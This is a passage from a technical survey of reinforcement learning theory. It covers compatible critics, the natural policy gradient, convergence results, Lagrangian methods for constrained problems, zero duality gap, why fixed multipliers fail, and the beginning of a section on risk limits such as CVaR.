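*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* states a slightly weaker version of the second condition, requiring only that the critic's features span the score functions. If every component of the score is a linear combination of the critic's features, an error orthogonal to the features is also orthogonal to the score. The critic can therefore have features beyond those needed to span the score functions.

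### The compatible critic for a softmax policy

Sutton and colleagues work out the compatible critic for a Gibbs policy, now usually called a softmax policy. Each state-action pair has a feature vector $\phi_{sa}$, and

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot\phi_{sa}}}{\sum_b e^{\theta\cdot\phi_{sb}}},\qquad \nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)=\phi_{sa}-\sum_b\pi(b\mid s)\,\phi_{sb}.$$

The natural compatible critic is therefore

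$$f_w(s,a)=w\cdot\Big[\phi_{sa}-\sum_b\pi(b\mid s)\,\phi_{sb}\Big].$$

The critic $f_w$ is linear in the same features as the policy, after subtracting their average in each state, so its own average in each state is zero: $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)f_w(s,a)=0$. This is also true of advantages but generally not of action values, so the critic is better understood as an estimate of the advantage. It has to get the relative values of the actions right within each state, but not each state's overall value. Adding any function of the state to the critic leaves the expected gradient unchanged, for the same reason that a baseline does.

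In the two-action example, a feature of 1 for "fast" and 0 for "slow" reproduces the policy $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The critic's values are $w(1-p)$ for fast and $-wp$ for slow. The true action values are 1 and 0, so the fit condition is

$$p\,[1-w(1-p)]\,(1-p)+(1-p)\,[0+wp]\,(-p)=p(1-p)(1-w)=0,$$

which gives $w=1$. The critic then equals the true advantages, $1-p$ and $-p$, and the resulting gradient is $p(1-p)$, as before.

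A footnote in the 2000 paper credits John Tsitsiklis with the remark that a critic linear in these features may be the only kind that satisfies compatibility. If compatibility has to hold for every $w$, the critic's gradient in $w$ must always equal the score, which depends on $\theta$ but not on $w$. The critic is therefore linear in $w$, apart from an added constant for each state-action pair.

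The policy may still be a neural network, in which case the critic's features are the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to all its parameters, again with the average over actions subtracted. The critic has one weight for each policy parameter, and its features change whenever the policy does. The critic also provides no information about state values, which many training methods need. *Neural Network Compatible Off-Policy Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) addresses this by training two critics, a compatible one for advantages and a separate deep network for state values.

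### What goes wrong without compatibility

A small example shows how an incompatible critic can mislead the policy. Each episode starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and ends after the agent chooses "up" or "down". Up is worth 1 more than down in state 1 and 2 less than down in state 2. The policy has a separate parameter for each state, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and currently chooses up with probability 1/2 in both states.

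The critic has a single slope $w$, its estimate of the gap between up and down in either state. Its values are $w/2$ for up and $-w/2$ for down. Least squares minimises $(1-w)^2+(-2-w)^2$ and gives $w=-0.5$, the average of the two gaps. Each component of the gradient is the visitation weight 1/2, times $p(1-p)=1/4$, times the gap:

| Parameter | True gradient | Gradient from the critic |
|---|---|---|
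| $\theta_1$ | 0.125 | −0.0625 |
| $\theta_2$ | −0.25 | −0.0625 |

The critic has the wrong sign in state 1, although it satisfies the fit condition. Refitting it after every update does not correct this, because the two parameters start equal and receive equal updates, so they stay equal and the fitted slope remains −0.5. The policy ends up almost always choosing down in both states. Expected reward still rises, because the improvement in state 2 outweighs the loss in state 1, but it rises by 0.25 instead of the available 0.75.

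Giving the critic a separate slope for each state restores compatibility, and least squares sets the slopes to 1 and −2. Simplifying the policy so that both states share one parameter $\theta$ also works, because the single-slope critic is compatible with that policy. The true gradient is then $0.125-0.25=-0.125$, and the critic gives $-0.0625-0.0625=-0.125$. The critic is as wrong about each state as before, but its two errors cancel when the contributions are added to get the gradient for $\theta$.

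*Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (2020) proves a general version of this second case. If the policy must act the same way in every state of a group, and the critic fits one set of action values to each group, the critic gives the exact rate at which reward changes as the policy starts to move toward any other policy with the same restriction.

### Theorem 3: convergence to a stationary point

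Sutton and colleagues used Theorem 2 to prove that a form of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, converges with function approximation. At iteration $k$, the algorithm finds critic parameters $w_k$ that satisfy the fit condition for the current policy $\pi_k$, and then updates

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\alpha_k\sum_s\rho^{\pi_k}(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi_k(a\mid s)\,f_{w_k}(s,a).$$

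Theorem 3 assumes a compatible critic, bounded rewards and bounded second derivatives of the policy's probabilities with respect to $\theta$. The step sizes must satisfy

$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\alpha_k=0,\qquad\sum_k\alpha_k=\infty.$$

For example, $\alpha_k=1/k$ meets both requirements. Shrinking steps keep the algorithm from overshooting repeatedly, and the infinite sum ensures that it can't stall before it reaches a point where the gradient is zero. Under these conditions, $\nabla J_R(\theta_k)$ converges to zero. This follows from a standard result on gradient ascent, because every update follows the exact gradient by Theorem 2.

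This was the first convergence proof for policy iteration with general differentiable function approximation, but it relies on strong assumptions. The critic must reach its optimum for the current policy before every policy update, and both the critic's fit and the policy update must be computed as exact sums over states, with no sampling noise. A program that learns from experience can only approximate these conditions.

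A zero gradient also doesn't guarantee the "locally optimal policy" the paper speaks of, because the gradient can be zero at a saddle point and nearly zero on a plateau far from any optimum. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) construct a chain of $H+2$ states with a reward only at the far end. The policy's parameters are the action probabilities themselves, and in every state the policy chooses the right action with probability below 1/4. With $H=600$ and $\gamma=600/601$, their bounds put the length of the gradient below $10^{-71}$ and the policy's value at least 75 below the optimum. The gradient is tiny because the agent almost never reaches the reward, so improving the critic would not help.

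### Compatible weights and the natural gradient

The weights of a compatible critic are useful in themselves. Kakade, in *A Natural Policy Gradient* (2001), showed that they equal the natural gradient. The ordinary gradient is the direction of fastest improvement for a given small change in the parameters, so it depends on how the designer happened to scale them. The natural gradient instead measures the size of a step by how much the action probabilities change. The measure is the Fisher information matrix,

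$$F(\theta)=\sum_s\rho^\pi(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)^{\top},$$

and the natural gradient is $F^{-1}\nabla J_R$.

To see the connection, put the compatible critic $f_w(s,a)=w\cdot\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$ into the fit condition and move the term with $w$ to the left:

$$\sum_s\rho^\pi(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi\,\nabla\log\pi^{\top}w=\sum_s\rho^\pi(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi\;Q_R^\pi(s,a).$$

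The left side is $Fw$, and by the policy gradient theorem the right side is $\nabla J_R$, so $w=F^{-1}\nabla J_R$ whenever $F$ is invertible. A program that has fitted a compatible critic can add a multiple of $w$ to $\theta$ without computing or inverting $F$.

In the two-action example, $F=p(1-p)$ and the ordinary gradient is also $p(1-p)$, so the natural gradient is 1 at every $p$. At $p=0.01$ the ordinary gradient is only about 0.01, so learning is slow even though the action "fast" is better. In the two-state example with separate parameters, the natural gradient is $(1,-2)$, the true gaps. The visitation weights cancel, so the policy learns as quickly in a rarely visited state as in a common one.

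Kakade demonstrated this effect in a two-state problem where the agent can stay or switch states. The agent initially spends 80% of its time in the less rewarding state. The ordinary gradient gives that state more weight, so the agent first learns to stay there, and its share of time in the better state falls from 20% to about $10^{-7}$ before recovering. The natural gradient reached the optimal policy about $10^7$ times faster.

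The natural gradient is also closely related to greedy improvement. For a softmax policy with linear features, an infinitely large step along it produces the policy that picks the action with the highest critic value in each state. Such a step along the ordinary gradient guarantees only a better-than-average action. Finite steps avoid the sudden policy changes of greedy methods.

Kakade compared these approaches on Tetris. A greedy method improved quickly and then deteriorated badly, while the natural gradient improved somewhat more slowly but did not deteriorate. The ordinary gradient performed poorly on the full-size board but eventually matched the natural gradient on a smaller one.

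The step size must be chosen separately from the direction. *Compatible Natural Gradient Policy Search* (2019) reports that the natural gradient converges quickly only if the objective includes an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the policy. Trust-region methods, covered in a later section, use the same matrix to limit each step.

### How deep actor-critic methods depart from the conditions

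Most actor-critic methods that use neural networks satisfy neither condition of Theorem 2. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO and the related A2C learn a critic for state values, while DDPG, TD3 and SAC, which are common in robot control, learn one for action values. Designers usually choose the critic's network for its accuracy and do not derive its features from the policy's score. The practical reason, according to Silviu Pitis's 2020 lecture slides on the 2000 paper, is that biased, incompatible critics perform better.

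The usual training targets are a second source of bias. Instead of waiting for the full return, a program often adds the next reward to the critic's own estimate for the next state, a technique called bootstrapping. With a learned state value $v$, the simplest estimate of the advantage is

$$\delta=r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')-v(s).$$

If $e(s)=v(s)-V_R^\pi(s)$ is the critic's error, the expected value of this estimate is

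$$\mathbb{E}[\delta\mid s,a]=A_R^\pi(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e(s')-e(s).$$

The last term does not depend on the action, so it drops out of the gradient like any baseline. The error at the next state remains, which is harmless if it is the same wherever the action leads, but biases the gradient if the critic overestimates the states that follow one action and underestimates those that follow another. Using $n$ actual rewards before the critic's estimate reduces the weight of the error to $\gamma^n$ but increases the variance. PPO usually averages over several values of $n$. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes its gradient samples as "nearly unbiased". This can be true only to the extent that the critic is accurate, and it does not account for the missing factor $\gamma^t$.

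Deep methods also update the critic only once or a few times before changing the policy, so the action values it is estimating change before it converges. The traditional remedy is to make the critic learn much faster than the actor, so that it has nearly converged whenever the actor updates. *Achieving $\epsilon^{-2}$ Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (2026) analyses an algorithm that updates the two together. In its bound, each critic update shrinks the old error by a constant factor and adds two new errors, one from sampling and one from the actor. The actor's error includes the distance between the current policy's action values and the optimal ones, so it shrinks as the policy improves.

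*Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Single-Loop (Natural) Actor-Critic with Compatible Function Approximation* (2024) studies a method that updates the actor and critic simultaneously and uses compatible features, which change with the policy. These features remove the error due to the critic's limited form, but the algorithm still has to estimate the critic's weights from samples while the policy changes.

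Without compatibility, some error generally persists no matter how long training lasts. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) proves its main result for critics that can represent the policy's true state values exactly. An extension drops this assumption, and the bound then cannot fall below a level that depends on the critic's approximation error. This error enters the bound twice, because a biased actor update also moves the critic's target.

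Some recent work uses "compatibility" for a different requirement from that of Theorem 2, namely that the policy's score functions can represent the critic's advantages. *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (2026), which studies learning from a fixed dataset, proves that this holds in two cases: a softmax policy with a separate parameter for every state and action, with any critic, and a softmax policy with linear features whose critic uses the same features. The requirement ensures that the policy can change in the way the critic's advantages indicate, but not that those advantages are correct. The failing example above meets it because the policy can favour either action in each state independently, but the critic favours the wrong action in state 1.

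### Global convergence and approximation error

For almost two decades, policy gradient methods were generally guaranteed only to converge to a stationary point. Agarwal and colleagues then proved that, for softmax policies with one parameter per state and action, ordinary gradient ascent converges to the best possible policy if the gradients are exact, the step size is constant and small enough, and the process can start in any state. Their proof gives no rate of convergence, and they conjectured that the time to converge can grow exponentially with quantities such as the number of states.

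The natural gradient does far better in this setting. Its update multiplies each action's probability by $\exp(\eta A_R^\pi(s,a))$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough $\eta$, it comes within $\epsilon$ of the optimal value after at most

$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\epsilon}$$

updates. At $\gamma=0.99$, where values can be as high as 100, an error of 1 takes at most 20,000 updates. The number of states and actions does not appear in the bound.

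This result assumes exact advantages. For policies with fewer parameters, Agarwal and colleagues bound the damage from an imperfect compatible critic. They compare the natural gradient's best policy in $T$ updates with any fixed policy, which may be the optimal one. The expected gap in value is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[W\sqrt{\frac{2\beta\log m}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_{\text{stat}}}{1-\gamma}}+\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}\,\right].$$

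Here $m$ is the number of actions, $W$ limits the size of the critic's weights, and $\beta$ measures how sharply the score can change with $\theta$. The first term disappears with more updates. The second comes from the error $\epsilon_{\text{stat}}$ in fitting the critic to limited data, and disappears with more data. The factor $\kappa$ is large if the data barely cover some directions in feature space that matter to the comparison policy.

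The third term, $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$, remains. It is the mean squared error of the best compatible critic on the states and actions that the comparison policy visits. Theorem 2 only requires the critic to be fitted on the states and actions that the current policy visits, so the gradient can be exact while the critic is wrong about states that a better policy would reach. The greedy method in Young and Sutton's example went wrong for the same reason. At $\gamma=0.99$, a typical error of 0.01 on the comparison policy's states allows a loss of up to 1 in total value.

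In *Linear Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Log Linear Policies*, Yuan, Du and colleagues improved the first term, the optimisation error, for softmax policies with linear features. With suitable step sizes, this error shrinks by a constant factor at each update. Faster convergence does not remove the approximation error from such a bound.

But a large approximation error need not prevent convergence to the best policy. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, show this in problems with a single state. Four actions have rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the policy is a softmax with two features per action. Assigning the same four feature vectors to the actions in different orders barely changes how well a linear function can fit the rewards, but it changes which algorithm succeeds:

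| Features of the actions worth 9, 8, 7, 6 | Error of the best linear fit | Reward reached by ordinary gradient | Reward reached by natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,−2), (−1,0), (0,1), (2,0) | 14.23 | 9 | 9 |
| (0,−2), (0,1), (−1,0), (2,0) | 14.32 | 8 | 9 |
| (−1,0), (0,−2), (0,1), (2,0) | 14.56 | 9 | 8 |

All three errors far exceed 3, the largest possible loss, so a bound based on approximation error is uninformative here. Mei and colleagues prove that the natural gradient converges to the best action from every starting point if and only if the least-squares fit gives that action the highest value. In the last row the fitted values are −0.6, 3.6, −1.8 and 1.2, so the algorithm converges to the second action. Their version of the algorithm weights all actions equally in the fit, whereas Kakade's weights them by the policy's probabilities.

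The conditions for the ordinary gradient are harder to pin down. Mei and colleagues proposed a pair of conditions, one of which requires some linear function of the features to rank all the actions correctly. They later found a counterexample to their theorem. Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, repaired it by adding a condition on the geometry of the features. For three actions with features $\phi_1,\phi_2,\phi_3$, in order from best to worst, it is

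$$(\phi_2-\phi_3)\cdot(\phi_1-\phi_3)>0.$$

If this product is negative, shifting probability from the worst action to the middle one can also reduce the best action's probability relative to the worst. For example, features of (8,0), (2,5) and (2,1) fit rewards of 12, 8 and 4 exactly, but the product is −4. From some starting points, gradient ascent then fails to reach the best action whatever the step size, even though the gradient is exact and the approximation error is zero.

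Both papers describe a compatible critic as one that can represent the policy's values exactly. This is stricter than the condition in Theorem 2, which allows large errors as long as they are orthogonal to the score.

When the ranking and geometric conditions hold, Lin and colleagues prove convergence even if the agent sees only noisy rewards for the actions it tries. With a suitably small constant step size, the expected loss after $T$ updates is of order $1/T$. These results assume that no two actions have equal average rewards and cover only problems with one state. In multi-step problems, the action values change with the policy, so the correct action ranking can change during learning.

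## Applying the theorem to costs through a Lagrangian

The proof of the policy gradient theorem works equally well for a cost, so writing $c$ for $r$ throughout gives the gradient of expected cost:

$$\nabla J_C=\sum_s\rho^\pi(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,Q_C^\pi(s,a).$$

A program can estimate the reward and cost gradients from the same recorded steps.

The standard way to combine them is the Lagrangian, which subtracts a charge for excess cost from the reward:

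$$L(\theta,\lambda)=J_R(\pi_\theta)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi_\theta)-d\big),\qquad\lambda\ge0.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of cost: one unit of cost cancels $\lambda$ units of reward. For a given $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant and drops out of the derivative, which leaves

$$\nabla L=\sum_s\rho^\pi(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,\big[Q_R^\pi(s,a)-\lambda\,Q_C^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

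Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, calls this the Lagrangian policy gradient theorem. His proof treats $r-\lambda c$ as the reward of an ordinary MDP and repeats the original argument, which works because reward and cost have the same discount factor. The proof leaves $\gamma$ out of the Bellman equation, so it counts visits without discounting. For $\gamma<1$, the exact gradient needs the factor $\gamma^t$ here as well.

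Because the Lagrangian is the value of a single mixed reward, any algorithm that maximises ordinary reward can maximise it for a given $\lambda$. Bossens compared REINFORCE with a version that follows the Lagrangian gradient, on an inventory problem and two small grid worlds whose dynamics he altered after training. The score was the reward minus 500 times any excess cost. The Lagrangian version scored higher in all five tests, with −134 against −9,444 in one and −259 against −512 in another. A penalty this heavy favours any method that takes account of cost, so the comparison mainly confirms that the gradient works as intended.

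The mixed reward must not depend on $\theta$, or its derivative would add a term to the gradient. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (Wray, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2022) meets this condition by design. In its model, the agent pursues a lower-ranked objective but may sacrifice only a set amount of each higher-ranked one. The paper penalises an action by $\max\{0,-A^*(s,a)-\eta\}$, where $A^*$ is the higher objective's advantage under its own optimal policy and $\eta$ is the permitted loss. Since $A^*$ does not change with the policy in training, the original proof applies unchanged. If the penalty had used the advantage under the current policy, the formula would have been missing a term.

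### One critic or two

An algorithm can learn one critic for the mixed signal $Q_R-\lambda Q_C$ or separate critics for reward and cost. Both approaches give the same gradient if the critics are compatible. Spooner and Savani (2020) prove in *A Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm with Downside Risk Constraints* that if two compatible critics each minimise their own squared error, their combination can replace $Q_R-\lambda Q_C$ without biasing the gradient. The proof applies Theorem 2 of Sutton and colleagues to each critic and adds the results.

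Let $w_R$ and $w_C$ be the two sets of fitted weights. As in the earlier derivation of the natural gradient, they satisfy $Fw_R=\nabla J_R$ and $Fw_C=\nabla J_C$. A single compatible critic for the mixed signal has weights $w$ with $Fw=\nabla J_R-\lambda\nabla J_C$. If $F$ is invertible, then

$$w=w_R-\lambda\,w_C,$$

which is also the natural gradient of the Lagrangian. In the two-action example, reward and cost have the same action values, so $w_R=w_C=1$ and the natural gradient is $1-\lambda$.

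The approaches differ once $\lambda$ changes, as it does in most constrained methods. Changing $\lambda$ by $\Delta\lambda$ moves the single critic's target by $-\Delta\lambda\,Q_C$. With costs of up to 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, $Q_C$ can reach 100, so raising $\lambda$ by 0.1 can lower the target by 10. The critic is then wrong until it learns the new values, even if the policy has not changed. With two critics, only the coefficient that combines them has to change. In both approaches, the critics still have to keep up with changes in the policy.

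If a separate cost critic also estimates state values, the program can use it to estimate $J_C$ and compare the estimate with the limit. A single critic of the mixed return cannot provide this estimate, because a mixed value of 5 could mean a reward of 5 and no cost, or a reward of 105 and a cost of 100 at $\lambda=1$. However, a single critic needs less memory and computation, and its training directly reduces the error in the quantity the actor uses.

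For any critic that is linear in fixed features, compatible or not, least squares gives the same combined estimate whether one critic is fitted to the sum or two critics are fitted to its parts. A neural network's best fit to a sum is generally not the sum of the best fits to its parts, so two networks can give a different gradient from one. The theory doesn't establish which gradient is more accurate.

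A large multiplier causes problems in both designs. At $\lambda=50$, an error of 0.1 in the cost values affects the update as much as an error of 5 in the reward values, and the size of the update grows roughly in proportion to $\lambda$. Spooner and Savani rescale $w_R-\lambda w_C$ to length 1 before each update and found that this made learning more stable.

### Why the duality gap is zero

The Lagrangian gradient shows how to improve a policy at a given price of cost, but not whether any price leads to the solution of the constrained problem. Let $J^*$ be the highest reward that a feasible policy can earn, and let

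$$D(\lambda)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$$

be the dual function, the highest value of the Lagrangian at price $\lambda$. A feasible policy has no excess cost, so its Lagrangian is at least as high as its reward. Therefore $D(\lambda)\ge J^*$ for every $\lambda\ge0$. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that makes this upper bound as low as possible, and the duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and $J^*$.

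The dual problem is attractive because it has only one variable for each cost limit. For each policy, $L(\pi,\lambda)$ is affine in $\lambda$, so $D$, the maximum over policies, is convex. A program that can evaluate $D$ can therefore minimize it by simple descent. But if the duality gap is positive, the minimum of $D$ is not the optimal value of the original problem.

A duality gap can arise when a problem is not convex, and constrained reinforcement learning is not convex in the action probabilities. In the two-step problem of Nota and Thomas, the expected reward is $\gamma p_1p_2$. The policy with $p_1=p_2=0$ earns nothing, and the policy with $p_1=p_2=1$ earns $\gamma$. Averaging their probabilities gives $p_1=p_2=1/2$, which earns only $\gamma/4$, half the average of the two rewards.

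Averaging the expected visits $x(s,a)$ avoids this loss. The first policy never reaches the second state, so all the visits there come from the policy that always collects. The averaged visits therefore belong to a policy that continues with probability 1/2, always collects, and earns $\gamma/2$. This works in every MDP, because reward and cost are linear in $x$ and the average of two achievable sets of visits is also achievable.

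In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) used this fact to prove that the gap is zero when rewards and costs are bounded and some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). Their result covers continuous states and actions as well as finite problems, with any number of cost limits.

With a single cost constraint, let $J^*(b)$ be the best reward under a cost limit of $b$. Take an optimal policy for each of two limits, $b_1$ and $b_2$, and average their state-action visit frequencies with weights $\mu$ and $1-\mu$. The resulting policy has reward $\mu J^*(b_1)+(1-\mu)J^*(b_2)$ and cost at most $\mu b_1+(1-\mu)b_2$. The best reward at the averaged limit is therefore at least this high, so $J^*$ is concave.

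A concave function lies on or below its tangent at any point. Let $\lambda^*$ be the slope of a tangent at the actual limit $d$. It cannot be negative, since loosening the limit never lowers the best reward. For every policy $\pi$,

$$J_R(\pi)\;\le\;J^*\big(J_C(\pi)\big)\;\le\;J^*(d)+\lambda^*\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

The first inequality holds because $\pi$ is feasible when the limit equals its own cost, and the second holds because the tangent lies on or above $J^*$. Moving the last term to the left gives $L(\pi,\lambda^*)\le J^*(d)$ for every policy, so $D(\lambda^*)\le J^*(d)$. Since $D$ is never below $J^*(d)$, $D(\lambda^*)=J^*(d)$ and the duality gap is zero. Slater's condition rules out a vertical tangent, which could occur if $d$ were the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. The slope $\lambda^*$ is the rate at which the best reward rises as the limit is loosened.

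In the reviews published by NeurIPS, one reviewer of *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) objected to its use of Slater's condition. The condition is usually paired with convex constraints, where it already implies a zero gap, so the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion. However, the constraints here are convex in the state-action visit frequencies but not in the policy. The reviewer later accepted that the result is not trivial, but still considered the condition strong because a designer can set limits that no policy meets.

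The argument also relies on the same transition probabilities applying to every policy. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers cost limits that must hold under the worst of several possible transition models. The worst model can differ between policies, so averaging the policies' visit frequencies no longer averages their worst-case costs. The paper gives an example where the duality gap is positive and disappears only when there is a single possible model.

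### What parameterised policies lose

The theorem of Paternain and colleagues concerns the set of all policies, whereas a policy gradient method searches only a family $\pi_\theta$. Suppose that the family can approximate every policy to within $\varepsilon$, meaning that for each $\pi$ there is some $\theta$ with

$$\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{in every state }s.$$

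A small error at each step could add up over a long run. Paternain and colleagues prove that it changes the shares of visits, which sum to 1, by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total. They conclude that the minimum $D_\theta^*$ of the dual function for the restricted family satisfies

$$J^*\;\ge\;D_\theta^*\;\ge\;J^*-\big(B_R+\lambda_\varepsilon B_C\big)\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $B_R$ and $B_C$ bound the reward and cost per step, and $\lambda_\varepsilon$ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter limit, which leaves room for the approximation error in the cost. If no policy can meet the tighter limit, $\lambda_\varepsilon$ is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

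The formula is too optimistic by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ if $J_R$ and $J_C$ are discounted totals, as they are in the paper. The last factor should be $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, because converting shares of visits into totals multiplies them by $1/(1-\gamma)$. The printed version is correct if the values are scaled to a per-step average.

In a simple survival problem, an agent earns 1 per step until it makes a fatal mistake, and no cost limit is active, so $\lambda_\varepsilon=0$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the best policy never makes the mistake and earns 100. If every policy in the family has at least a 0.0005 chance of the mistake at each step, then $\varepsilon=0.001$ and the family's best reward is $1/(1-0.99\times0.9995)\approx95.3$. The loss of 4.7 exceeds the printed bound of 0.1 but is within the corrected bound of 10.

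Paternain and colleagues say there is "(almost) no price to pay" for using parameters. The NeurIPS reviewer thought this exaggerated, because $\gamma$ is usually close to 1 and networks rarely reach the accuracy shown to be possible in approximation theory. The extra factor strengthens the objection. Paternain and colleagues also point out that common policy networks do not satisfy the assumption. In continuous control, a network typically outputs only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. However large it is, such a network can't represent a policy that sometimes swerves left and sometimes swerves right but never drives straight ahead.

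They tested the effect in a grid world with two bridges, where the shorter route uses an unsafe bridge that the agent must avoid with 99% probability. When the policy had a separate entry for every state and the Lagrangian was maximised exactly for each value of the multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. When the policy had to treat groups of neighbouring states alike, the gap grew with the size of the groups, and with the largest groups the agent could not learn a successful policy.

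### Why a fixed multiplier is not enough

With a zero gap, it is tempting to find $\lambda^*$ and then solve an ordinary problem with reward $r-\lambda^*c$. The two-action example shows why this can fail. Its Lagrangian is

$$L(p,\lambda)=p-\lambda(p-0.3)=(1-\lambda)\,p+0.3\lambda.$$

| $\lambda$ | Lagrangian | Best $p$ | Expected cost | $D(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.5p+0.15$ | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
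| 0.9 | $0.1p+0.27$ | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 1 | $0.3$ | any | 0 to 1 | 0.30 |
| 1.1 | $-0.1p+0.33$ | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The dual function reaches its minimum of 0.3 at $\lambda=1$. This equals the best feasible reward, so the gap is zero, as the theorem requires. But at $\lambda=1$ the Lagrangian is the same for every $p$, so its gradient, $(1-\lambda)p(1-p)$, is zero everywhere and gradient ascent leaves the policy where it started.

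When $\lambda<1$ the gradient pushes $p$ towards 1, and when $\lambda>1$ it pushes $p$ towards 0, so no fixed $\lambda$ leads to $p=0.3$. This can be hard to notice at first if $\lambda$ is close to 1. At $\lambda=0.99$ and $p=0.3$ the gradient is only 0.0021, so a short training run may appear to respect the limit while the policy drifts slowly towards "always fast".

If the agent may use only deterministic policies, the dual function is the same, because in each row of the table some deterministic policy is among the best. The dual minimum is still 0.3, but the only feasible policy is "always slow", which earns 0, so the gap is 0.3. The averaging argument fails because deterministic policies can't split their visits between "fast" and "slow". Their best reward jumps from 0 to 1 as the limit reaches 1, so it is not a concave function of the limit. Always taking a trained stochastic policy's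 most probable action, as Bossens did in his tests, can lose the benefit of randomizing.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a multi-step example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability at each place is optimal and divides the time equally among the base and the two regions.

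With two requirements, the two multipliers act as rewards for time spent in the regions, while time at the base earns a reward of 1. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent does best by returning to the base as often as possible, which is every second step. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that multiplier's region forever. If both equal 1, every policy is equally good. So no choice of multipliers singles out the optimal policy.

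The four researchers who gave this example had described the constrained and penalised problems as essentially equivalent when the gap is zero in their earlier zero-gap paper. They explain in the later paper that the optimal values agree but the sets of optimal policies may differ. Every solution of the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$, but some maximisers may break the limit or earn too little reward. If $\lambda^*>0$, the maximisers that solve the constrained problem are those whose expected cost is exactly $d$.

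This difficulty arises whenever all the optimal constrained policies are stochastic. For a fixed $\lambda$, the Lagrangian defines an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. At $\lambda^*$, that policy maximises the Lagrangian but does not solve the constrained problem. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves with equal probability, every strategy has the same expected result, but only playing each move with equal probability remains safe if the opponent can respond. A constrained policy must likewise remain optimal when $\lambda$ is free to change. The post also notes that infinitely many sets of visits maximise the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$, so an algorithm can't be expected to find the right one by chance.

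A fixed penalty can work for other kinds of goal. If the Lagrangian has only one maximiser at $\lambda^*$, that policy is the solution. Wray and colleagues can also use fixed multipliers, because their limits apply to each action separately instead of to an average. They derive a lower bound on the multiplier, above which the penalty for any forbidden action outweighs its benefit. A fixed penalty can also suit a designer who wants to express a preference but has no particular limit in mind. Spooner and Savani trained an agent with a fixed penalty on risk to choose among three gambles with average rewards of 1, 4 and 3. After about 5,000 samples, it had settled on the third, which can't produce a loss. An agent without the penalty should prefer the second.

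To limit average cost, though, a program generally has to keep adjusting $\lambda$ or enforce the limit in some other way at each update.

### Limits on risk

The theory so far applies to expected costs that add up over time. Designers sometimes want instead to limit the spread of outcomes, the worst outcomes or the probability of a bad one. These quantities are not linear in the visits $x(s,a)$, so replacing $r$ with $c$ in the theorem does not give their gradients.

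In the two-action example, the variance of the cost is $p(1-p)$, so a variance limit of 0.1 permits only values of $p$ below about 0.11 or above about 0.89. The agent can therefore meet the limit by nearly always choosing "fast", and averaging two policies that meet the limit can produce one that violates it. The derivative of the variance also contains the product $J_C\nabla J_C$, and multiplying estimates of the two factors from the same run generally gives a biased result.

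Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, treat limits on the worst outcomes. Let $C=\sum_t\gamma^tc(s_t,a_t)$ be the total cost of a single run, which varies from run to run. The value-at-risk at level $\alpha$ is the smallest number that $C$ stays at or below with probability at least $\alpha$. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst $1-\alpha$ fraction of runs, and they compute it as

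$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_\nu\Big\{\nu+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)^+\big]\Big\},$$

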